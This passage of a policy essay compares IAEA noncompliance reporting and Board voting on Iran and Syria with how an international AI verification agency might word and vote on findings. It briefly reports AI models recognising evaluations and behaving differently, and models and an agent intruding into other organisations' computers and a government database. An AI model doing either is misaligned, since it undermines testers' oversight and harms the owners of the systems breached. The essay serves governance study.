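ElBaradei's third written report on Iran, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), contained a harsh conclusion and a reassuring one.

The harsh conclusion was that Iran had concealed many of its nuclear activities, "with resultant breaches of its obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement. The evidence was very strong, because Iran had by then admitted most of it. Inspectors had found particles of enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared stocks. Waste samples had contained a uranium compound from experiments that Iran first denied and then acknowledged. Iran had blamed leaking valves for the loss of 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas, but now conceded that it had used the gas to test centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It had been working on centrifuges for 18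 years and on laser enrichment for 12, and had separated a small amount of plutonium.

Two paragraphs later ElBaradei wrote that "to date, there is no evidence" linking the undeclared material and activities to a nuclear weapons programme. In the next sentence he added that, given Iran's "past pattern of concealment", the agency would need time before it could conclude that the country's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful.

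"No evidence" can mean that inspectors looked in the right places and found nothing, or that they had not yet been able to look. John Carlson told Findlay that ElBaradei meant "proof" when he wrote "evidence". Findlay calls ElBaradei's sentence technically true but unnecessary, and insensitive to the mood on the Board. The caveat that followed did little to help, since anyone could quote the sentence without it.

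The American governor, Ken Brill, read a statement accusing the agency of "dismissing important facts that have been disclosed by its own investigation". ElBaradei answered that the agency's objectivity had improved its reputation since Iraq. So most of the argument was about the reassuring sentence, although the harsh sentence was better supported and mattered more in law.

The Board's resolution adopted the words "failures" and "breaches" but made no finding of noncompliance. The Board noted the report "with appreciation" and commended the Secretariat's "professional and impartial efforts" (IAEA, 2003). Iran also influenced the wording. A US official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Iran Slapped for Clandestine Nuclear Activities* said that Iran had hinted during the Board's meeting that it might not conclude an agreement on wider inspections if it disliked the resolution. Iran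 later relented.

### Syria, May 2011: "very likely"

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syria cleared away the remains, built something else there and said the original building had been a missile facility. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and took samples. Syria would not show them the debris or any documents to support this claim, and it refused to let them return.

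Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei, therefore had to reach a conclusion with no confession and no building to inspect. In May 2011 he reported that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" and that Syria should have declared it. According to Findlay's summary of the evidence, the building resembled a known type of reactor and could not have served the purpose Syria claimed. The site had cooling water from the Euphrates, a power supply and little earthquake risk. Samples contained particles of chemically processed uranium, and a photograph from a member state supported the allegation that Syria had disguised the building's shape. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*, Amano told the Board that Syria had had ample time to cooperate and that "we had obtained enough information to draw a conclusion".

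He did not write "non-compliance", "breach" or "violation", and he hardly needed to. Syria's agreement required it to declare a reactor before building it, so once the Board accepted that the undeclared building was a reactor, it followed that Syria had violated the agreement.

The Board's resolution repeated the Secretariat's "very likely" in its preamble (IAEA, 2011). But the finding itself, as Findlay describes it, stated as fact that Syria had built an undeclared reactor, and held that this constituted noncompliance. Dropping the qualifier may be unavoidable when a body has to decide yes or no, but the writer of a technical report should expect it.

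Former officials disagreed about whether this was wise. Mark Fitzpatrick, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, welcomed the agency's willingness to draw reasonable conclusions about a state that would not cooperate. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the safeguards department, thought the case was weaker than one based on a clear violation. He thought the agency should have demanded a special inspection first, because a Syrian refusal would have given the Board something firmer to report. Russia accepted that Syria might have done something wrong, but opposed the resolution because it believed a reactor that no longer existed threatened nobody.

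Amano also closed a smaller matter in the same report. Inspectors had found unexplained uranium particles at a research reactor in Damascus, and Syria had eventually let them visit a related plant. He wrote that Syria's statements were "not inconsistent with the Agency's findings" and moved the matter to routine inspections. This wording falls well short of confirming that Syria had told the truth, but it was enough to end the dispute.

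### Iran, May 2025: "not in a position to provide assurance"

The Board partly shaped this report through the wording of its request. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), in November 2024 the Board requested a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of possible undeclared nuclear material, which was to address the agency's ability to verify "the non-diversion of nuclear material". The wording about verification closely follows paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement, so the governments that wanted a finding had requested an assessment that could support one.

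The report's decisive passage was about Iran's past activities. Murphy (2025), in *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*, quotes the conclusion that three sites, and possibly others, were "part of an undeclared structured nuclear program". Iran ran the program until the early 2000s, and some of the work used undeclared nuclear material.

Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, set out the evidence in detail. They argue for reporting Iran to the Security Council, so their adjectives should be discounted somewhat. The agency concluded that at Lavisan-Shian Iran had used uranium metal, from about 10 kilograms it had produced and never declared, to make devices that start the chain reaction in a bomb. At Marivan, Iran had tested full-scale implosion systems four times in 2003. It had moved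 equipment from Varamin, a secret uranium-processing plant, to a warehouse at Turquzabad. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three of these four sites, all of which Iran had cleaned up.

The agency could say much less about the present. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Rafael Grossi said that without Iran's help the agency would "not be in a position to provide assurance" that the nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful. This wording is easy to defend because it describes only what the agency knows and makes no claim about what Iran is doing. It also leaves Iran to provide the reassurance, which fits paragraph 19 well.

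The speech did not quite match the report. Grossi named Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, the sites where uranium particles were found, and said that Iran had failed to declare material and activities at "these three" locations. The written conclusion that Murphy quotes lists Lavisan-Shian instead of Marivan. The difference may have been a slip in shortening a long text, but an accused state could use it to dispute the finding.

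The United States, Britain, France and Germany planned to base a draft resolution on the report, and the Board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June. By then governments were reading the report in opposite ways. According to Murphy, Israel said it showed that Iran was determined to complete a weapons programme. Iran argued in its *Note explicative* (2025), sent to the agency on 3 June, that the absence of any proof of military diversion confirmed that the programme was peaceful. Neither conclusion follows, because a programme that ended in the early 2000s does not establish what a government intends two decades later, and the agency's statement that it cannot give assurance does not confirm that the programme is peaceful.

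The argument became much more serious when Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June, the day after the finding (IAEA, 2025). Within days Grossi told CNN that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, and Iran's foreign ministry accused him of having obscured this in his report. His statements were compatible, because the agency had concluded that Iran once ran a secret programme and that it could not vouch for the present one, but not that Iran was building a bomb. But he was explaining this difference on television during a war. A report on a case this dangerous should list what the agency has not concluded as prominently as what it has.

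Albright and colleagues had the opposite complaint. They thought the word "structured" was misleading because Iran's weapons work had continued after 2003, though it was smaller and better hidden, and they wanted the agency to describe all of it.

### What the writer has to choose

A technical report can state only the facts or also draw a legal conclusion. Keeping to the facts protects the Secretariat's reputation for neutrality, but governments without experts may not know whether those facts amount to a breach, and governments that would rather not act can pretend not to know. A legal conclusion makes that pretense harder, but it puts the staff in the role of a court whose judgment the Board must either endorse or publicly reject. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi took a workable middle course on one point in June 2025. Iran had stopped applying a rule that requires early notice of new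 nuclear facilities, and he called this "contrary to its legal obligations", citing the relevant article of the safeguards agreement. An AI agency's staff could do the same throughout a report, matching each fact to the clause it bears on and leaving the overall finding to the council.

The treaty should also specify who drafts the report. According to Findlay, Blix consulted widely in advance and then left the text mostly alone. ElBaradei had early drafts sent to his own office and adjusted the language, although a former aide denies that he ever changed a report substantially. Technical staff tend to resent such editing, but somebody has to consider how 35 governments will read a sentence. Letting staff who disagree attach a short dissent would be a sensible safeguard. In the Syrian case, for example, one experienced inspector thought the building could not have been a reactor. His colleagues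 heard him out and overruled him, and he then argued his case on Egyptian television.

**Stated confidence.** The agency gave the Board a sense of how sure it was by using "very likely", which it could not have done with "no evidence" or "serious concern". But it attached no number to the phrase, and readers differ widely over what such words mean. Findlay sees little point in standardising terms such as "breach" and "serious concern", because the cases vary so much. A fixed scale would suit probability better, since "very likely" can mean the same in every case. A percentage could look more precise than it is, though, because nobody can calculate the chance that a demolished building was a reactor, and the figure would still be a judgement by people who might be wrong.

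A refusal of access is usually easier to prove than whatever the state is hiding. In 2003 ElBaradei listed concealment as a separate failure by Iran, alongside the undeclared uranium. The agency was more hesitant in 2010, after Syria refused an inspection at the Damascus research reactor. The legal adviser told Board members at a briefing that a flat refusal would "not be consistent with safeguards obligations". According to a leaked American cable that Findlay cites, diplomats heard him begin the word "violation" and stop. Heinonen, then head of safeguards, said privately that he would have called it noncompliance.

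Some caution is justified, because inspections are sometimes postponed for ordinary reasons. In 2013, during the civil war, UN security officials advised the agency to postpone a visit to the same reactor. The next year Syria said it was ready to receive inspectors, knowing that the advice had not changed. The sentence "no inspection took place" would have described both the refusal and the postponement, so the report should record what inspectors asked for, when, what answer they got and what the visit would have allowed them to check. It can also point the Board to the most important site, as the agency did in February 2026. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026) describes a confidential report that singled out Isfahan because of a new enrichment plant and the near-bomb-grade uranium stored there.

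The agency would miss a great deal without intelligence from member states. By Findlay's count, North Korea was the only major case up to 2015 that the IAEA Secretariat detected by itself. But the governments that supply intelligence have their own aims, and the accused state cannot easily answer evidence it may not be allowed to see. Iran's foreign ministry accused Israel of supplying false information for the 2025 report, according to VOV's *Iran rejects IAEA report on nuclear activities*. Findlay recommends that the Secretariat use only intelligence it is reasonably confident is credible, and that it add caveats. It would also help if the report identified which conclusions would stand without any intelligence, so that the Board could see how much it was taking on trust from one of its own members.

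**Confidentiality.** States and companies let inspectors in partly because inspectors keep secrets, and publishing a source's information can endanger the source. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking how a finding was justified, as with Blix's 1993 report on North Korea, which is still not public. Secrecy also often fails. Reuters had the confidential 2025 report almost at once. According to Albright and colleagues, that report revealed that Iran had obtained the agency's internal documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. The safest course is to write the main text as if everybody will read it and put the sensitive details in an annex. But if all the strongest evidence is in the annex, the main text will make the case look weaker than it is.

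### What AI inspectors could measure

These choices get harder when the evidence is about software. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the IAEA's authority depends on physical measurement. Inspectors can count centrifuges without having to match the abilities of what they are inspecting. There is no comparable measurement of a model's capabilities. A test can show that a model is able to break into a computer network, for example, but if the model fails the test, that does not show that it is unable to. The testers may have prompted it badly, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Rost cites research in which models detected, with up to 80% accuracy, that they were being evaluated.

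This makes the phrase "no evidence" even more likely to mislead than it was in 2003. "We found no evidence that the model can help design a pathogen" might follow a month of expert testing or a single afternoon of it. The sentence is useful only if the report also describes what the testers tried, how much access they had and whether their method would probably have revealed the ability if it existed.

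Rost's contrast is a little too neat, because the hardest sentences in the nuclear reports were also inferences. Laboratory samples established that Iran had handled undeclared uranium, but they did not establish why, and most of the dispute in 2003 and 2025 was about Iran's reasons. Still, the nuclear inspectors had a solid base of physical facts for their inferences. In an AI case, the main trace of a training run may be a set of computer logs held by the company under suspicion.

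The strength of the report's factual basis depends on the question. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what a state has declared and looking for what it has not. For declared computing, inspectors would verify that a model was produced as claimed and has the required properties. For undeclared computing, they would check that the use of every known data centre is fully accounted for and that nobody has a hidden one.

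Measuring how much computing a data centre has done is the nearest equivalent to weighing uranium. Sensors such as power meters can help estimate the amount, and inspectors can compare the estimate with the declaration. A report can plainly state the result as a quantity with a margin of error. Inspectors have to infer what the computing was for, and devices that intercept the data passing between chips might help them do so. The weakest claim a report can make is that the finished model cannot do something.

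Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence: security features in the chips, network devices, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They consider these largely independent, so that each could catch a violation the others missed. The agency should therefore report how many sources support a conclusion and check that they are separate, since a national intelligence service may have got its information from the same employee who contacted the inspectors. For now the human sources are the most readily available, and states could probably evade the technical ones until much more research is done. The agency's first reports might therefore rest mainly on testimony and intelligence, which accused states can most easily call political.

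Baker and colleagues also warn that compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its aim. If inspectors establish that a training run stayed below a limit, the report should contain that finding, and not a claim that the model is safe.

### Two conclusions for one data centre

Suppose an agreement obliges states to report every training run above 10²⁵ operations. A state declares that a data centre with 20,000 AI chips performed 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations over 90 days, all to serve customers. The agency estimates from power readings that each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which comes to about 6.2 × 10²⁵ for the site over the same period. If that total is accurate to within 10%, between 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations are missing from the declaration.

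For five weeks the traffic between the chips also looked like training. The operator says that it was testing a new cooling system and that a software update erased the logs. Inspectors have asked three times for backup copies, and the state has not supplied them.

A cautious Director General might conclude:

> The State's records account for about 60% of the computing that the agency's power readings indicate. The operator attributes the difference to cooling system tests and to logs lost in a software update. To date, there is no evidence of an undeclared training run. The agency will continue its discussions with the State.

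A bolder one might write:

> The site performed between 1.9 and 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations that the State did not declare. Traffic between the chips makes it very likely (at least 80%) that nearly all of this work was a single training run, which the State should have reported. The State has not supplied the backup logs that inspectors requested three times. The agency is not in a position to provide assurance that the State has declared every run above the limit.

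After reading the first text, the council would almost certainly ask for more information and return to the matter at its next meeting. Any member that wanted a finding would have to argue against the agency's words, which the accused state would quote repeatedly. The traffic pattern is plainly evidence of a training run, so the text's third sentence is true only if "evidence" means "proof", as it apparently did for ElBaradei.

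The second text gives the council two grounds for acting: the probable run and the agency's inability to verify the declaration. The missing logs could be a third, since Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The state's friends on the council would now be the ones who had to explain why an 80% probability was not enough, or why the state had not produced the logs.

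The bolder text also has faults. It leaves out the operator's explanation, which might be true, since a cooling test would keep the chips busy and might produce similar traffic. The 80% figure depends on the inspectors' experience, and they would have little in the first years. If the backup logs turned up later and supported the operator's explanation, governments would trust the next report less.

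I would revise the second draft before sending it, and would not send the first. The revision would add the operator's explanation, the inspectors' reasons for doubting it, and a statement that the agency has reached no conclusion about what the model can do or why anyone trained it. The council could then find that the state had failed to report a run without claiming to know what the run was for.

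## Voting on a breach and reporting it to the Security Council

If inspectors report that an undeclared training run is "very likely", the agency's board would still have to vote on whether the agreement has been broken. At the IAEA, the results of such votes have depended partly on the evidence, but also on which governments held seats that year, how the Board treats abstentions, and what its members wanted from the accused state.

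### How the Board counts votes

The outgoing Board chooses 13 of the next Board's 35 members, and the General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Each member has one vote. Article VI of the Statute requires a two-thirds majority for the budget and a few other matters. A finding of noncompliance needs only a majority of the members "present and voting", and the Board's rules treat a member that abstains as not voting. If 12 governments abstain, a vote of 12 to 11 is enough, so about a third of the Board can find a state in breach.

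Abstaining therefore makes the resolution easier to pass than voting no, but a government that abstains can still tell the accused state that it did not support the resolution.

The accused state's safeguards agreement entitles it to join the Board's discussion. It can vote only if it has a seat, and it keeps that vote because the Statute has no rule on conflicts of interest. South Korea sat on the Board when the governors discussed its own undeclared experiments in November 2004. Accused states would often sit on an AI agency's council, because the states with the most data centres would insist on seats.

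### Five votes on Iran and Syria

The Board prefers consensus, but it has had to vote on its most disputed cases.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Finds Iran in noncompliance | 22 | 1 (Venezuela) | 12, including Russia and China | 0 |
| February 2006 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 (Cuba, Syria, Venezuela) | 5 | 0 |
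| June 2011 | Finds Syria in noncompliance and reports it | 17 | 6, including Russia and China | 11 | 1 |
| June 2025 | Finds Iran in noncompliance | 19 | 3 (Russia, China, Burkina Faso) | 11 | 2 |
| September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 (Russia, China, Niger) | 8 | 1 |

The 2025 figures come from the Washington Examiner's *IAEA report showing Iranian noncompliance preempted Israeli attack*, and the 2026 figures come from Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed both resolutions and also voted yes in the earlier cases.

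Russia and China changed their votes the most. They abstained in 2005, voted yes in 2006 and voted no in the last three votes in the table. Their yes vote in 2006 followed a bargain made a few days earlier, in which the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany agreed that the Council would take no action on Iran before March. The Council imposed sanctions that December. In 2011, when Russia and China voted against reporting Syria, the Council discussed the case but took no action. These are only two cases, but it makes sense that the Board's vote gives an early indication of what the Council will do, since all five permanent members normally sit on the Board.

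Most of the abstentions come from developing countries, many of which see inspections as a way for nuclear powers to control everyone else's technology. Some of the yes votes also had little to do with Iran's nuclear program. India supported both early resolutions on Iran while it was negotiating a civil nuclear deal with Washington, and in January 2006 the American ambassador publicly warned that the deal could fail in Congress if India voted the other way. Egypt voted yes that February after the sponsors added a reference to a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Syria, which the Board later found was building a secret reactor at the time, voted no.

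None of this means the Board was wrong about Iran, which had admitted most of the undeclared work by then. The vote counts are also only a rough guide to opinion, since two thirds of the seats rotate and a resolution can gain or lose votes simply because the Board's membership has changed.

The voting rule mattered more than the number of no votes. All five resolutions would have passed even if the Statute had required two thirds of the votes cast, but a threshold based on the whole Board would have been much harder to meet. The finding on Syria received 17 votes, one short of a majority of the whole Board. If the Statute had required two thirds of all members, or 24 votes, only the February 2006 resolution would have passed, and the September 2026 resolution would have failed by one vote. The real effect would probably be smaller, because some abstainers might have voted yes if the sponsors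 had needed them. Still, anyone drafting an AI treaty should do similar calculations before adopting "a majority of those present and voting".

### Why South Korea and Egypt escaped a finding

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers four years earlier. They had made only about 200 milligrams, but had enriched some of it to 77%, not very far below the level that bomb designers want. Other scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982. South Korea had declared none of this until it began reporting under a new agreement on wider inspections, which made the old experiments hard to hide.

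The Egyptian case came to light partly because Egyptian scientists had published papers about their work. Egypt had not declared some imported uranium or some small experiments in which researchers irradiated uranium and thorium. It said it had understood its obligations differently, and it corrected its declarations.

The Secretariat reported South Korea and Egypt to the Board, and both times the Board ended its discussion with a summary by the chair rather than a vote. The chair called South Korea's failures a serious concern, but noted that the quantities were not significant, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea had cooperated. The Board treated Egypt in much the same way.

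These are good reasons for a mild response but weaker reasons for finding no breach, because a state that confesses and corrects its records has still broken its agreement. In 1992 the Board found Romania in noncompliance and informed the Security Council without asking it to act. That case involved even less plutonium, about a tenth of a gram. The work dated from the Ceaușescu dictatorship, and the new government had itself invited the inspectors to look into it. The Board also found Libya in noncompliance and informed the Council in the same way in March 2004, eight months before the decision on South Korea, so its members knew they had this milder option.

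The cases probably ended differently because the governments wanted different things. Romania's new leaders had no reason to protect Ceaușescu's reputation, while South Korea campaigned to stay out of the Security Council and had powerful friends. The timing also mattered. At the same meeting, the Board had to deal with Iran, which had just agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, and it would have been awkward to report South Korea over milligrams of nuclear material but not report Iran. South Korea and Egypt both later voted to report Iran.

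### Should governments make the finding?

Findlay accepts that every noncompliance case has caused political controversy, but he still wants governments to make the finding. He considers controversy inevitable when the judges are governments "with divergent interests and allegiances". His argument rests on three claims, and the cases since 2015 cast some doubt on all three.

He begins with the Secretariat's reputation. Inspectors need states to let them in and believe their measurements, and they can keep that trust only if they remain "apolitical, neutral, and technical". Announcing that a government has broken a treaty would make them look like prosecutors. But accused states blame the inspectors anyway, as Iran blamed Grossi in June 2025, and outsiders often can't tell the Secretariat from the Board. The Washington Examiner wrote that an IAEA "report" had declared Iran noncompliant, then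 quoted the Board's resolution as if it were the report's text.

Separating the roles does seem to protect the Secretariat a little. After the September 2026 vote, Iran's mission accused the Board of adopting another "political resolution", according to Reuters. That complaint was aimed at the governments, as Findlay would want. An AI agency could not expect the same separation to protect it completely.

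Findlay also thinks the Board "must take responsibility for declaring a state to be in non-compliance", since a finding can lead to sanctions or worse and governments will have to bear the consequences. An international official cannot impose sanctions and does not answer to voters. This is the strongest part of his case, but voting lets governments shield their allies, and many avoid responsibility by abstaining. In June 2025, 11 of the Board's 35 members abstained on one of the most consequential questions it has faced.

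The governments that vote also do not control what happens next. Israel, which had no vote on the resolution, began bombing Iran the next day. It has not said publicly whether the IAEA's report influenced its decision, so nobody can claim that the finding caused the attack. Either way, the governments that voted yes could hardly take responsibility for a war that another country started.

Finally, Findlay argues that discretion is necessary in marginal cases, where the evidence is "suspicious but not damning". He says no definition will settle these cases in advance, and the IAEA needs room for diplomatic and technical solutions that its founders did not foresee. That seems right for marginal cases, but Romania and South Korea had both admitted what they did, so discretion there had little to do with doubtful evidence. It allowed the Board to treat similar admissions differently, and every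 state accused since then can ask why it should be treated more harshly than South Korea was.

A less drastic remedy than Goldschmidt's automatic findings would be to leave the vote with governments but have the treaty require the council to publish its reasons whenever it declines to find a breach. The council would also have to explain how the case differs from earlier ones. Under such a rule, it could still have protected a friend such as South Korea, but it would have had to do so publicly and would have struggled to distinguish the case from Romania's. Findlay also favors more openness, recommending that the IAEA publish its annual report on how safeguards worked in practice, with more detail on individual states, because "the troubling record of some states" has stayed out of sight for too long.

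### When the accused state holds a veto

None of the states in these cases could veto a Security Council resolution, whereas the most important AI cases would involve states that can. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires comprehensive safeguards only of members without nuclear weapons. This leaves out the five countries it recognises as nuclear-armed (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which are also the permanent members of the Security Council. They let the IAEA inspect some civilian plants under voluntary agreements, but they choose which plants to offer. The IAEA's procedure has therefore never had to work against a state with a veto.

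An AI agreement could not exempt the same countries, because the leading developers are in the United States and China. Without those two, the agency would have very little to inspect.

Suppose the data centre whose operator could not produce its backup logs is in China, and the Secretariat reports that an undeclared training run is very likely. If the agency's council had the same members as the IAEA Board of June 2025, the 19 governments that voted to find Iran in noncompliance could find China in noncompliance by 19 votes to 14, even if every government that abstained on Iran sided with China.

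If the building were in Texas instead, the finding would be against the United States, which is one of the 19, along with many of its allies. Even if all 14 of the others voted for a finding, it would fail unless at least three of the 19 changed sides or six abstained. On the same evidence, this council would be far more likely to condemn China than the United States.

Although governments would not vote on AI exactly as they voted on Iran, Chinese negotiators would surely do this calculation before signing anything, and would ask for different members or a higher threshold. If a finding needed two thirds of all 35 members, 12 governments could protect either country just by abstaining. The drafters would therefore have to choose between a voting rule that China would reject and one under which the council could almost never find against either of the two countries that matter most.

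Suppose the agency's council makes the finding anyway, and the Director General reports it to the Security Council. The accused state cannot stop the Security Council from discussing it, because putting a matter on the agenda is a procedural decision, which needs nine of the 15 votes and which no member can veto. Sanctions also need nine votes, but any permanent member can veto them, and an accused permanent member would do so.

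Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain Security Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its own invasion of Ukraine. Since April 2022, the General Assembly has held a debate within ten working days of a veto, so the United States or China would at least have to defend itself in front of every other government if it vetoed a resolution against it. The Assembly could then recommend measures but could not order them.

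A country with a veto can also use it to protect other countries. If an American company ran an undeclared data centre in a friendly Gulf state, the United States could block sanctions on that state. China could do the same for a partner that rented computing power to Chinese developers.

A finding without sanctions would still have some value. Other governments could cite it when they restricted trade, and the accused state's own courts or legislature might take it up. But the agency might lose more than the state, which could respond by shutting the inspectors out. A Director General who foresaw that would have a strong reason to write the cautious version of the report, using the words "no evidence".

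The permanent members have agreed to a way around the veto once. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. The sanctions returned in September 2025 over the objections of Russia and China. Both had accepted the clause ten years earlier, but it applied only to Iran. The United States or China would probably be much less willing to accept a clause that applied to itself.

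### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The Council's discussion of AI gives some idea of how it would receive such a case. At the end of 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece promised in a joint statement to keep following AI's implications for the Council's work. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, the statement's careful wording reflected disagreement among UN members about whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

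France, which held the Council's presidency in September 2026, then called a meeting of ministers on the most advanced AI systems. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's remit.

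The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained his reasons in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). That summer, models built by OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers, although both companies had promised to make their models more secure. France judged the risk serious enough to bring to the Council, and Barrot added that it would be naive to assume governments had heard about every incident. He summoned the heads of the two companies, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, along with Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's models had attacked.

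At the meeting, Barrot compared AI with the atom and said that the international community "must now regulate AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He urged governments to write common rules within the UN and build a global system for governing AI, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

The United States refused. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure" and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This was already US policy a year earlier, when Kratsios told the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

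China was more supportive of the UN, but not obviously more open to inspections. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and called for a global framework with broad consensus, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also asked countries to improve their regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology that force countries to choose sides, a fairly clear reference to American restrictions. Fu also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China initiated. It would be hard to find China in breach under a framework that needs broad consensus, because China would be part of that consensus.

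According to Shang and Tan, Russia's deputy ambassador said each country should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. Britain's position was closer to France's. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

The people who build AI made more specific requests. Altman wanted fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents, and Amodei wanted ways for states to verify what the most advanced models can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a shared reporting mechanism and a common definition of an incident. Without a common definition, an AI agency's council would have to decide what counted as an incident before it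 could decide whether a state had failed to report one.

The Center on International Cooperation notes that on the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. If an agreement had required prompt notice of such incidents, Australia could have asked whether the United States had broken it, and an AI agency's council might have voted that it had. But the complaint would then have gone to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto and had just rejected the idea of global governance.

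Guterres continued his efforts on 24 November, telling the Council that governments should work toward a multilateral framework for AI risks with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wanted companies to be held accountable.

### Other places to send a case

If the Security Council cannot act against the countries that matter most, a treaty could send findings somewhere else.

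An AI agency could report to an assembly of all its members, or to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Interest in AI is already widespread in the General Assembly. The Center on International Cooperation counts 128 of 194 speakers who raised it in the 2026 general debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The IAEA already gives its full membership a modest role, since its General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote if the Board recommends it.

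An assembly can embarrass a government but may not be able to stop it. In March 2022, after Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine, 141 countries voted to condemn it in the General Assembly, and Russia carried on with the war. An AI agency's assembly would have more leverage if it could take away something valuable, such as access to computing power or shared safety research. Poorer members would feel that loss, but the United States and China would probably feel it less, because they would be supplying most of the benefits.

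The chip-exporting countries in Belfield's plan could act on a finding within weeks and without the UN, but they could hardly act against the United States, which is one of them. A penalty against China would look like the existing export controls under another name, and Fu's complaint about "small circles" shows how Beijing would describe it. China could also encourage its partners to take their disputes to the organisation in Shanghai, which might lead to two agencies, each finding the other's members in breach.

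The chip-making states would be more credible if they only enforced findings. A council with wider membership would decide whether a state had broken the agreement, and the chip-making states would promise in advance to act on its decision. This would prevent them from finding a competitor in breach on their own, but it would not solve the problem of the United States.

**A channel between Washington and Beijing.** The United States and China have started on something much smaller. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Borenstein and Peltz. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting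 incidents after the summit. In the same week, Kratsios rejected global governance in New York. American officials evidently do not object to exchanging information with a rival, as long as no third party judges them.

This kind of channel suits an emergency. If a Chinese model attacks an American power company, or the reverse, each government needs to know quickly whether the other ordered the attack or had lost control of the system, and they can exchange that information without a vote. But a notification doesn't formally establish a breach, as a finding would. If one side stays silent or lies, the other can only complain, and countries like Australia may never learn what the two told each other.

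The United States and the Soviet Union tried for years to settle arms control violations in private. Their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences came with a joint commission to discuss compliance. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, whose location seemed to violate the treaty. The Soviet Union insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and with no outside body to decide, the argument continued until 1989, when Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to tear the radar down. Bilateral talks did settle the dispute, even though the Soviet Union could have vetoed any Security Council resolution, but they took six years. The evidence in that case was a building that satellites could photograph at any time, whereas a training run may last three months and leave only logs.

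An AI agency could make more use of the American-Chinese channel if the treaty required both governments to send it a copy of every notification. The Secretariat would then have a dated record of what each side admitted, which it could compare with its own measurements. Both governments might well refuse, since privacy is much of the channel's appeal. But sharing copies would be a much smaller concession than accepting a verdict, and it would give a later council firmer evidence for a vote than power readings and a missing set of backups.

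## How long the IAEA took from report to finding

Since 1991 the IAEA's Board has found a state in noncompliance seven times, including Iran twice. It made six of these findings within six weeks of receiving the report it relied on, but the first finding on Iran took 684 days. The longest delays usually came before the Board received the report, often while inspectors argued with a government about access. In both Iranian cases the Board also waited months after its finding to report the case to the Security Council.

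### Dates and intervals

The number in brackets is the number of days since the previous date in the row.

| Case | Grounds for suspicion | First report to the Board | Report behind the finding | Finding | Board reports to the Security Council | First Council response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 3 April 1991 | 11 July 1991 (99) | Same report | 18 July 1991 (7) | Same day | 15 August 1991 (28) |
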